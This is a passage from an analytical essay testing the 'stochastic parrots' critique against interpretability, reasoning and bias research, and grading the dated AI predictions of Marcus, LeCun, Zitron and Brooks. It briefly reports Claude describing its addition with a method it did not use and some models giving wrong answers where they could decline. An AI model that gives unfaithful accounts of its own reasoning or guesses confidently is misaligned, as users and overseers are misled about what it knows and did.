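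They then trained a second, smaller network to read the board position from the model's internal activity. It got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the researchers applied the same method to an untrained model. The model might never use this information, so they also tested whether changing its internal record of a disc's colour would change its next prediction. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the record alone. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

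The Othello result shows that a text predictor can build and use a model of the situation behind its text. But Othello is a very small domain, and a list of moves contains everything there is to know about the position, while a newspaper doesn't contain everything about the events it reports.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network, used it to trace which internal features led to an answer, and then altered those features in the model itself. They found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was in the nineties, the other worked out that it ended in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. The feature that handles endings in 6 and 9 was also active in a list of references,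 where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sum.

When researchers asked Claude how it had done the addition, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had evidently learned a different method for doing the sum, and picked up the schoolbook explanation from people's writing. This is equally good evidence that the model was really calculating and that, as Bender warned, a fluent account may have nothing to do with what happened inside the machine.

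They also gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and Claude wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green". Claude produces one token at a time, but here it had selected the line's last word several words ahead. The method has serious limits, though, and gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

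The best evidence on the other side comes from planets. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions almost perfectly. Newton explained such orbits with one law,

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further, to predict forces instead of positions. If it had learned something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical formula, and the formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

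They tested Othello models in a similar way. When the models reconstructed a board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models had kept the information needed to predict moves and tracked the rest less accurately.

The planet experiment shows that excellent predictions are weak evidence of a deeper theory, and this applies to benchmark scores as well. It doesn't show that the model had learned nothing about the solar system, since Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits very well without knowing the force law. The model's training also didn't reward it for finding forces. Vafa and colleagues gave the problem to general language models too, including OpenAI's o3, which did no better, although they could have recited Newton's law.

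Gyges relies on a more hopeful result from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on text and models trained on images represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The best pairs scored about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. Gyges nonetheless takes the result as proof that text-only models converge on a shared model of the world.

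### The Tower of Hanoi and the limits of reasoning

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), which many sceptics welcomed. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

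On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, and sometimes better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the point of failure, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Critics of the paper objected that a model's failure to write out a long list of moves may have little to do with its ability to reason. The table below uses illustrative values of ten tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy on each move.

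| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Accuracy therefore still collapses even when each step is very reliable. Shojaee and colleagues also limited the models to about 64,000 tokens, which on these assumptions would make puzzles with 13 or more discs impossible to solve. The limit can't explain all the failures, since the models were already failing by about ten discs. Small random errors also don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

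*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also reported that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs if he let them write a program that prints the moves. He later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that parts of it were wrong, but some of the puzzles were indeed impossible.

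Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They split the task into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each. If five copies each make an independent mistake once in 1,000 moves, a majority will be wrong on the same move only about once in 100 million moves. They would then have about a 99% chance of finishing a million moves without an error.

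The people who designed that system did the planning, so its success shows that unreliable steps can add up to a reliable result, but doesn't show that the model could have organised the work. The 2026 proofs are a better answer to the Apple paper, because the models had to find the method as well as carry it out. Progress has also been quick. Yuen had given his open problem to GPT 5.5 a month before he saw OpenAI's proof, and the model had made little headway. *The Illusion of Thinking* describes the limits of the models of early 2025, not of language models in general. But today's models also fail on some problems, and Fortnow doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP, the harder relative of VP ≠ VNP, in his lifetime "by man or machine".

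### The warnings of 2021

Bender and colleagues chose a poor example to show how much energy language models use. They cited an estimate that the search for a translation model had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) put the figure at about 3.2 tonnes and found that the earlier estimate was based on a misunderstanding of how the search worked. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 released 552 tonnes, so the general warning about energy use was sound.

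Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). The agency now expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours a year (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a second, but the total keeps growing because people and companies use AI much more.

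Bias has also persisted, though not always in the form that Bender and colleagues expected. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed models statements in African American English or standard American English and asked them to sentence hypothetical murderers. The models chose death 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for the others. Bigger models showed less overt racism but more of this covert kind. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) tested 22 newer models on pairs of CVs, swapping male and female names, and they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Models that simply repeated the prejudices of the web would probably favor men, so later training may have introduced a bias of its own.

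Developers have mostly ignored the advice to collect only as much data as they can document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) gave companies a low average score for disclosure, 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The real decline may be smaller, because the researchers changed their questions and the list of companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

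The warning that readers would mistake fluency for knowledge has held up best. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate.

How often this matters depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor,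 Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 400, it gives 236 false answers, which is 28% of all the answers it gives. If the other does so on 4%, it gives 16, which is under 3%. Both may write equally fluent prose, and a reader has no easy way to tell which one to trust. These figures confirm the danger, but they also show that developers can greatly reduce it. All four are large, recent language models, so a fifteenfold difference between them can't be an unavoidable result of predicting text.

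Gyges writes that the theory behind the parrot phrase "has been falsified in every possible way", but also that no observation could falsify its central claim about meaning. The same claim can't be both falsified and unfalsifiable, so the table lists the claims separately.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only models can't do simple sums | Refuted | GPT-3 solved sums that were not in its training data |
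| Text-only models can't give sound advice about physical objects | Refuted | An early GPT-4 solved an unusual stacking puzzle, though nobody built the stack |
| A model can't learn what code does from its text alone | Mixed | Models predict many outputs, but their training text included tests and results |
| Models only stitch together text they have seen | Refuted | They proved theorems that nobody had proved |
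| Models contain no model of the world | Mixed | Othello models track the board, but a model of orbits missed the law of gravity |
| Apparent reasoning is something readers imagine | Mixed | Computers have checked the proofs, but a model's account of its own method can be false |
| Bigger models will use a lot of energy | Supported | Data centres' electricity use is likely to double by 2030 |
| Models will reproduce social bias | Supported | Researchers keep finding it, sometimes in unexpected directions |
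| Developers will use data they can't document | Supported | Companies disclose little about their training data |
| Readers will mistake fluency for knowledge | Supported | People trust longer answers more, and some leading models often guess |
| Form alone cannot yield meaning | Not testable | The answer depends on how one defines meaning |
| The field should change course | Not testable | It is a recommendation, which depends on values as well as facts |

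## The records of critics who made dated predictions

Bender and her co-authors gave almost no dates, so their papers are little evidence of how well sceptics forecast AI. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, Ed Zitron and Rodney Brooks made predictions that people can check. None of them worked on the parrots paper, so their mistakes shouldn't count against Bender, just as Yudkowsky's shouldn't count against Cotra. Judging each man's record requires knowing what he predicted, by when, what happened and whether he changed his mind.

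### Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 Marcus published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus. It opens with Hinton's bad advice about radiologists. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was soon proved wrong. Minerva set a surprising record on MATH that June, and ChatGPT came out in November.

But the title had no date, and Marcus later described his claim more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling (making models and their training data bigger) would not lead to human-level AI. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, someone who appears to be Marcus wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that scaling training data alone would not fix models' bad reasoning or their hallucinations (made-up facts).

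Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling would run out, has held up better, partly because it is harder to refute. Developers improved their models' reasoning with reinforcement learning and by letting them write for longer before answering, so Marcus can say that scaling alone didn't produce the gains. Kokotajlo had also predicted that developers would lose interest in making models bigger by 2025, but he described what they would do instead and expected AI to keep improving. His forecast was therefore much more informative about the next four years than the claim that scaling would run out. That claim is also disputed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that scaling will run out some day but clearly hasn't yet.

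Marcus also published lists of questions that language models got wrong. Alexander gave one set to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and later noted that updates had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, according to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*. Marcus was right that those models were unreliable, but the failures he listed were a poor guide to what the next models would do. He kept his general view, writing in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns".

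### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus's yearly predictions are easier to judge. His *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, covers seven predictions for 2024, including no GPT-5 and a price war among many models of about GPT-4's ability. He called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with o3, which OpenAI had just announced, as a possible exception. That exception is a big one, because o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath more than tenfold, and Marcus was still describing the year's models as GPT-4 with incremental changes.

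He admitted some of his other misses. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and after it raised one that valued the company at over $150 billion, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". AI-written misinformation had also done less damage than he feared. But he had predicted in December 2022 that people would start to die in incidents involving chatbots, and he counted the first such death in 2023. That was a good forecast because it named a new kind of harm. He also said that hallucinations would persist, and they have, although some models now guess much less than others.

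Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones had come true. Many of them were very safe. In nine, he predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, reasoning mistakes, weak regulation in the United States, or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before releasing them. He did worse when he predicted a change. He wrote with medium confidence that the big AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose steeply.

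Marcus then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Investment in AI infrastructure has kept growing in 2026, but he had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. He also expected his 2026 forecasts to be less accurate than the previous year's, because researchers had become more open to new ideas.

In a much larger grading, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and check them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and was most accurate in specific technical criticisms. This is a respectable result, given that his opponents often describe him as always wrong. But the total mixes forecasts with claims about what AI could do when he wrote, and someone can describe AI's current faults accurately without knowing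 how long they will last.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has also made one prediction that could embarrass him badly, in a bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and they agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

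Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, understanding a novel, or learning a video game in a few hours. The AI must also write short biographies, legal briefs without invented cases, and 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The hardest three tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of those three even if it does everything else.

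If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs the chance of success to be at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

for the bet to be worth taking on the money alone. Marcus only needs it to be below 91%, so his side of the bet is compatible with thinking that AI will probably succeed. The two men warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, with 54 forecasters, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

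In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged Marcus's related prediction correct that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading test but could not do any four of the tasks. Since then, AI systems have written long computer-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, which makes the task about converting proofs look much easier. The judges may have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a scientific discovery, and how much Alpöge helped Claude with it. They will also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer quality, which people disagree about even for books written by humans.

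The bet may be messy to settle, but Marcus has agreed in advance what it would show if AI did eight of the tasks. He couldn't then easily reply that tasks like these never required general intelligence.

### The llama with a bell on its tail

Another bet, whose deadline has passed, began in June 2022, when Alexander wrote that image generators would soon learn to combine objects as a prompt described. When asked for an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2, the best generator at the time, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor replied that it failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

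They bet on five image prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A model would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win $100 if, by 1 June 2025, a model had drawn at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

Three months later Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had correctly drawn the llama, a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Imagen wouldn't generate people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers complained that the pictures weren't right, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI, asked ten of its raters to check. Most accepted the cat, but they split five to five on the best llama because some thought the bell looked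 like a globe, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander then withdrew his claim of victory.

Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* tells the rest.

| Date of test | Model | Scenes correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, or 1 | Alexander, or Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
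| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The terms were precise, but the two sides still disagreed by more than two years about when the bet was won. Without an outside judge, Alexander would have kept a win he hadn't yet earned. He was right in the end, though, and Vitor was wrong that drawing these pictures would take human-level AI, unless GPT-4o counts as human-level.

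In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered this kind of combination. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus took less than an hour to find half a dozen new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong, including one for a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels. Alexander had also reported that a prompt for a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven failed.

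Marcus's objection is sound. But if the general ability is what matters, people need a way to measure it, and he predicted only that such failures will still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. He could make that prediction as precise as Vitor's by saying how many failures a stranger should find in an hour using unpublished prompts.

### LeCun and the object on the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, made bolder claims than Marcus. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object moves too, but LeCun said no text explains this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

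LeCun's claim that a model trained on text would never work out what happens when someone pushes a table had no deadline, but one correct answer is enough to refute it. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later. The example was famous by then and might have been in the training data, but early GPT-4 could also work out how to stack nine eggs and a laptop. LeCun's broader point, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be right, since robots remain bad at chores that a child can do. But he was wrong to assume that people never write down enough for a model to answer the table question.

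In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he made a prediction with a deadline. Five years later, he said, nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models, the kind that write one token at a time. His reasoning was that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ.

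If each step has even a tiny chance e of going wrong, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail, as with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that models can't recover is wrong, because reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back.

The prediction will probably fail, since its deadline is March 2028 and the leading chatbots still write one token at a time. LeCun still believes the idea behind it, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Like the people Matthews met in 2015, he has risked his career on his view.

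### Luu's audit of Zitron

Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, has the worst record of the four. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed any predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could ever prove wrong, or that were almost bound to come true. Roughly all the remaining predictions that had come due were wrong, and Luu thought Zitron's reasons were wrong too.

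Google expected its Gemini chatbot to have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. This is the clearest example because it has both a number and a date. He also said the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, and it sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he described Meta as a dying company and argued that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue grew by 22%, Google's by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%. That example is a little weaker because Zitron didn't say when Meta would die.

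Luu disclosed that he holds stakes in AI companies only through index funds and some early-stage investments, doesn't work for an AI lab, and once failed a telephone interview at one. He wrote in 2015 that people were underestimating how many jobs AI could take over, but in 2022 he harshly criticized futurists who had promised too much. He plainly can't stand Zitron's writing, did the audit on four hours' sleep, and expected it to contain several errors. After publication he corrected one, where he had mistaken a prediction about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5.

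Luu was also fairer to Zitron than the first critics were. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had predicted it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left the prediction out of his audit because any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

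Luu's audit is strong evidence against trusting Zitron, but it can't show that AI sceptics in general forecast badly. Luu picked Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen, after coming across a screenshot that mocked Zitron's predictions. For his earlier audit, *Futurist predictions*, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which is a much better way to learn about a group. Luu recommends another AI sceptic, the programmer whitequark, for sound reasoning.

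After his failed predictions, Zitron wrote that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", and from then on he made fewer predictions with dates. This protected his record more than it improved his forecasts. He also admitted in mid-2026 that models had improved a little.

### Brooks marks his own work

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments beside it.

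Brooks concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he had done pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic, although many readers had thought him a pessimist in 2018. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were at about 8%. He had also thought that a laboratory might have a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but no robot can do this yet.

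Brooks's prediction about AI was good but vague. He expected a "next big thing" to follow deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and said that researchers would already have published papers about it. Language models fit that description, and the paper that introduced the transformer came out in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. Language models are also a form of deep learning, so it's generous to say that they came after it.

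His worst miss was his prediction that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked within part of a major American city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than marking it wrong, because Waymo's staff can give stuck cars instructions remotely, and in 2018 people had been promising cars that needed no such help.

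The distinction is reasonable, but he doesn't apply it consistently. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, reviews his prediction that such taxis would not reach 50 big cities before 2028. This time he counted services with remote helpers and declared himself right early, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026. If services with remote helpers count for that prediction, they should also count in San Francisco, where he was wrong. Commenters on Hacker News made a similar complaint in a discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One thought his standard was so loose that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it, and another wanted him to use a public forecasting site instead of grading himself.

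Still, Brooks publishes enough for readers to catch him at this. Few forecasters on either side have done as much.

### The price of "not yet"

The third premise, that the critics contradicted the forecasters and were wrong, is true of Zitron and of LeCun's boldest claims. It is only partly true of Marcus, and Brooks has been right more often than wrong. But Marcus and Brooks may have achieved their accuracy easily, by predicting that things would not happen yet.

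A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date can't be proved wrong by a long wait, and Brooks comes close to admitting this. He now thinks his predictions about people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but because he phrased them as "no earlier than", he expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. Eleven of his fourteen predictions about robotics and AI include an earliest date or rule the event out before 2050, while only five include a latest date.

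An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose a breakthrough comes in the last of ten years, and each January four people give the chance that it will come that year. The skill score compares each person's Brier score with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

| Forecaster | Chance given each year | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
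| Sceptic | 5% | 0.0925 | −3% |
| Enthusiast | 50% | 0.25 | −178% |
| Baseline | 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Attentive forecaster | 5% for eight years, then 30%, then 60% | 0.027 | 70% |

The sceptic predicts no breakthrough every year and is right nine years out of ten. This earns an excellent Brier score, far better than the enthusiast's. But a baseline forecast that gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year, based only on the fact that they happen about once a decade, scores slightly better than the sceptic. Only the attentive forecaster noticed that something was about to change. The enthusiast also deserves their terrible score, because predicting a breakthrough every year is no more useful than never predicting one.

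In practice, nobody knows in advance that the right baseline is 10%, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. The baseline has to come from something known beforehand, such as how often similar predictions came true or where the trend was heading. For AI benchmarks, assuming no change would make optimists look better than they should, while assuming steady progress would reveal the poor record of sceptics who keep expecting a plateau.

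By this method, Marcus's sixteen correct predictions out of seventeen may be no better than expected. If a well-informed person would have given each prediction a 95% chance, about 16 (17 × 0.95) should have come true. Some of his safe predictions did contradict famous people. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly disagreed in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. If Musk meant 60% and Marcus would have said 1%, the outcome was about 2.5 times as likely under Marcus's forecast as under Musk's (0.99/0.40). Compared with a forecast of 5%, it was only 1.04 times as likely. Marcus therefore deserves some credit relative to Musk, but hardly any relative to the many people who also expected no such thing.

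Luu points out that a forecaster could also hide any number of failed predictions among statements that are nearly certain. Ten predictions made at 99% confidence that all fail have a Brier score of 0.98. Adding ninety truisms at 99.99% lowers the average to about 0.098, which looks excellent. But a baseline that assigns the same 99.99% to the truisms and 50% to the ten real predictions scores 0.025, so the forecaster's score is almost four times worse.

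Comparing forecasters on questions that someone else wrote avoids much of this trouble, because they can't fill the list with easy ones. Marcus recommended the AI Digest survey to his readers when he published his predictions for 2025. Comparing his score on its questions with Cotra's would be better evidence than his sixteen out of seventeen on a list he wrote himself.

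## How much expert consensus and public doubt should count

Few people will ever look up a forecaster's score. Most start from what experts generally think about AI or from their own sense that people exaggerate it. These starting points are less informative than they seem, though they are natural.

### A layperson and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagined a layperson who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, but can't study the subject long enough to settle it. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman thought the layperson could sometimes choose on good grounds, and he discussed five kinds of evidence the layperson might use.

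| Evidence | What a layperson can look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether each expert can answer the other's objections | Practised debaters seem better informed than they are |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | They may be copying one another |
| Credentials | Degrees, jobs and ratings from other experts | The people who award them may share the same mistakes |
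| Interests and biases | Who gains from being believed | Often both experts do |
| Track record | Whether earlier claims came true | A layperson can seldom find it |

Laypeople can't easily judge experts by their arguments, because most of the steps are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. A layperson may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other can't. This doesn't help much with stochastic parrots, because each side could answer the other. In a 2025 oral history of her field for Quanta Magazine, Bender said that she and Koller wrote their 2020 paper to end an argument that kept recurring on Twitter. "It did not put an end to it," she added. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, wrote a rebuttal as long as a paper, and Bender corrected some misunderstandings in his draft.

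Track records are easier to use, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone who knows astronomy can judge it now, but anybody in Santa Fe will be able to check it on that day. If a person's predictions like this keep coming true, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person has some special way of knowing.

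A correct eclipse forecast is unlikely to be luck. Any one place sees a total solar eclipse about once in 375 years, so someone who named a random date would be right about once in 137,000 tries. AI forecasts are usually easier to get right by luck. Anyone who extended the trend had a fair chance of coming close to the next year's benchmark scores.

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Agreement and credentials depend on the word of other experts, whom the layperson would also have to assess, but a prediction that came true does not. Once a layperson has identified one expert by a good record, that expert can vouch for others. But Goldman admitted that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to check one. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic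 and argues for giving up on the problem.

Anyone with a chatbot can eventually check many predictions about what chatbots will do, but no event will show everyone whether a chatbot understands. A track record can therefore help a layperson judge the forecasters' claims, and the critics' claims about particular tasks, much more than the critics' central claim about meaning.

### Ten experts who count as one

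Two experts who agree seem more convincing than one, and a thousand seem more convincing still. Goldman used Bayes factors to show why this can be wrong. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and a second expert, Y, agrees. Y's agreement adds a factor of

If we already know that one person, X, believes a claim, the weight that a second person's agreement adds depends on how much more likely that person, Y, would be to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false).

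If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y has some chance of noticing X's mistakes.

For example, suppose an expert working alone would endorse a claim 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and the listener starts out undecided. In the last row of the table, nine experts check X's work separately, and each agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong.

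| Who endorses the claim | Bayes factor | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 2.3 | 70% |
| Ten experts who worked separately | About 4,800 | 99.98% |
| X and nine who copy X | 2.3 | 70% |
| X and nine who check X's work | 31 | 97% |

A minority can outweigh a majority. If X and six followers endorse the claim while three experts working separately reject it, the combined factor is about 0.18, and the claim has a 16% chance of being true.

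In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if people chose which expert to follow by looking at results, because a large following would then be some evidence that the expert gets good results. But a listener who has already seen the results learns little more from the size of the following.

Most of the best-known AI forecasters belong to one community, and some borrow one another's estimates or publish together. Agreement among ten of them is therefore worth much less than ten independent opinions. The critics influence one another too. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that researchers who wanted their work to last more than two or three years had to "take a side", because the side they took dictated how they looked at problems.

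### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence against trusting experts' forecasts is Tetlock's 2005 study. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that it covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that it ran for almost 20 years and that each question had three possible outcomes. An expert might have to estimate the chances that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%.

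Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Accuracy depended little on qualifications or access to secret information, but it did depend on how the experts thought. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and often said "however" foxes. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than guessing and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much.

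The experts in Tetlock's study of political judgment knew more than laypeople, so it is unfair to cite the study, as people often do, to show that experts know nothing. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the uninformed, did very badly. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, passes on the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that the study made guessing look good by asking hard questions with a narrow range of answers. It left out easy ones, such as whether an economy would grow by a million per cent. But Collins rightly considers extrapolation a fairer comparison than laypeople, and the experts did badly against it. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts were anonymous and had no prize to win.

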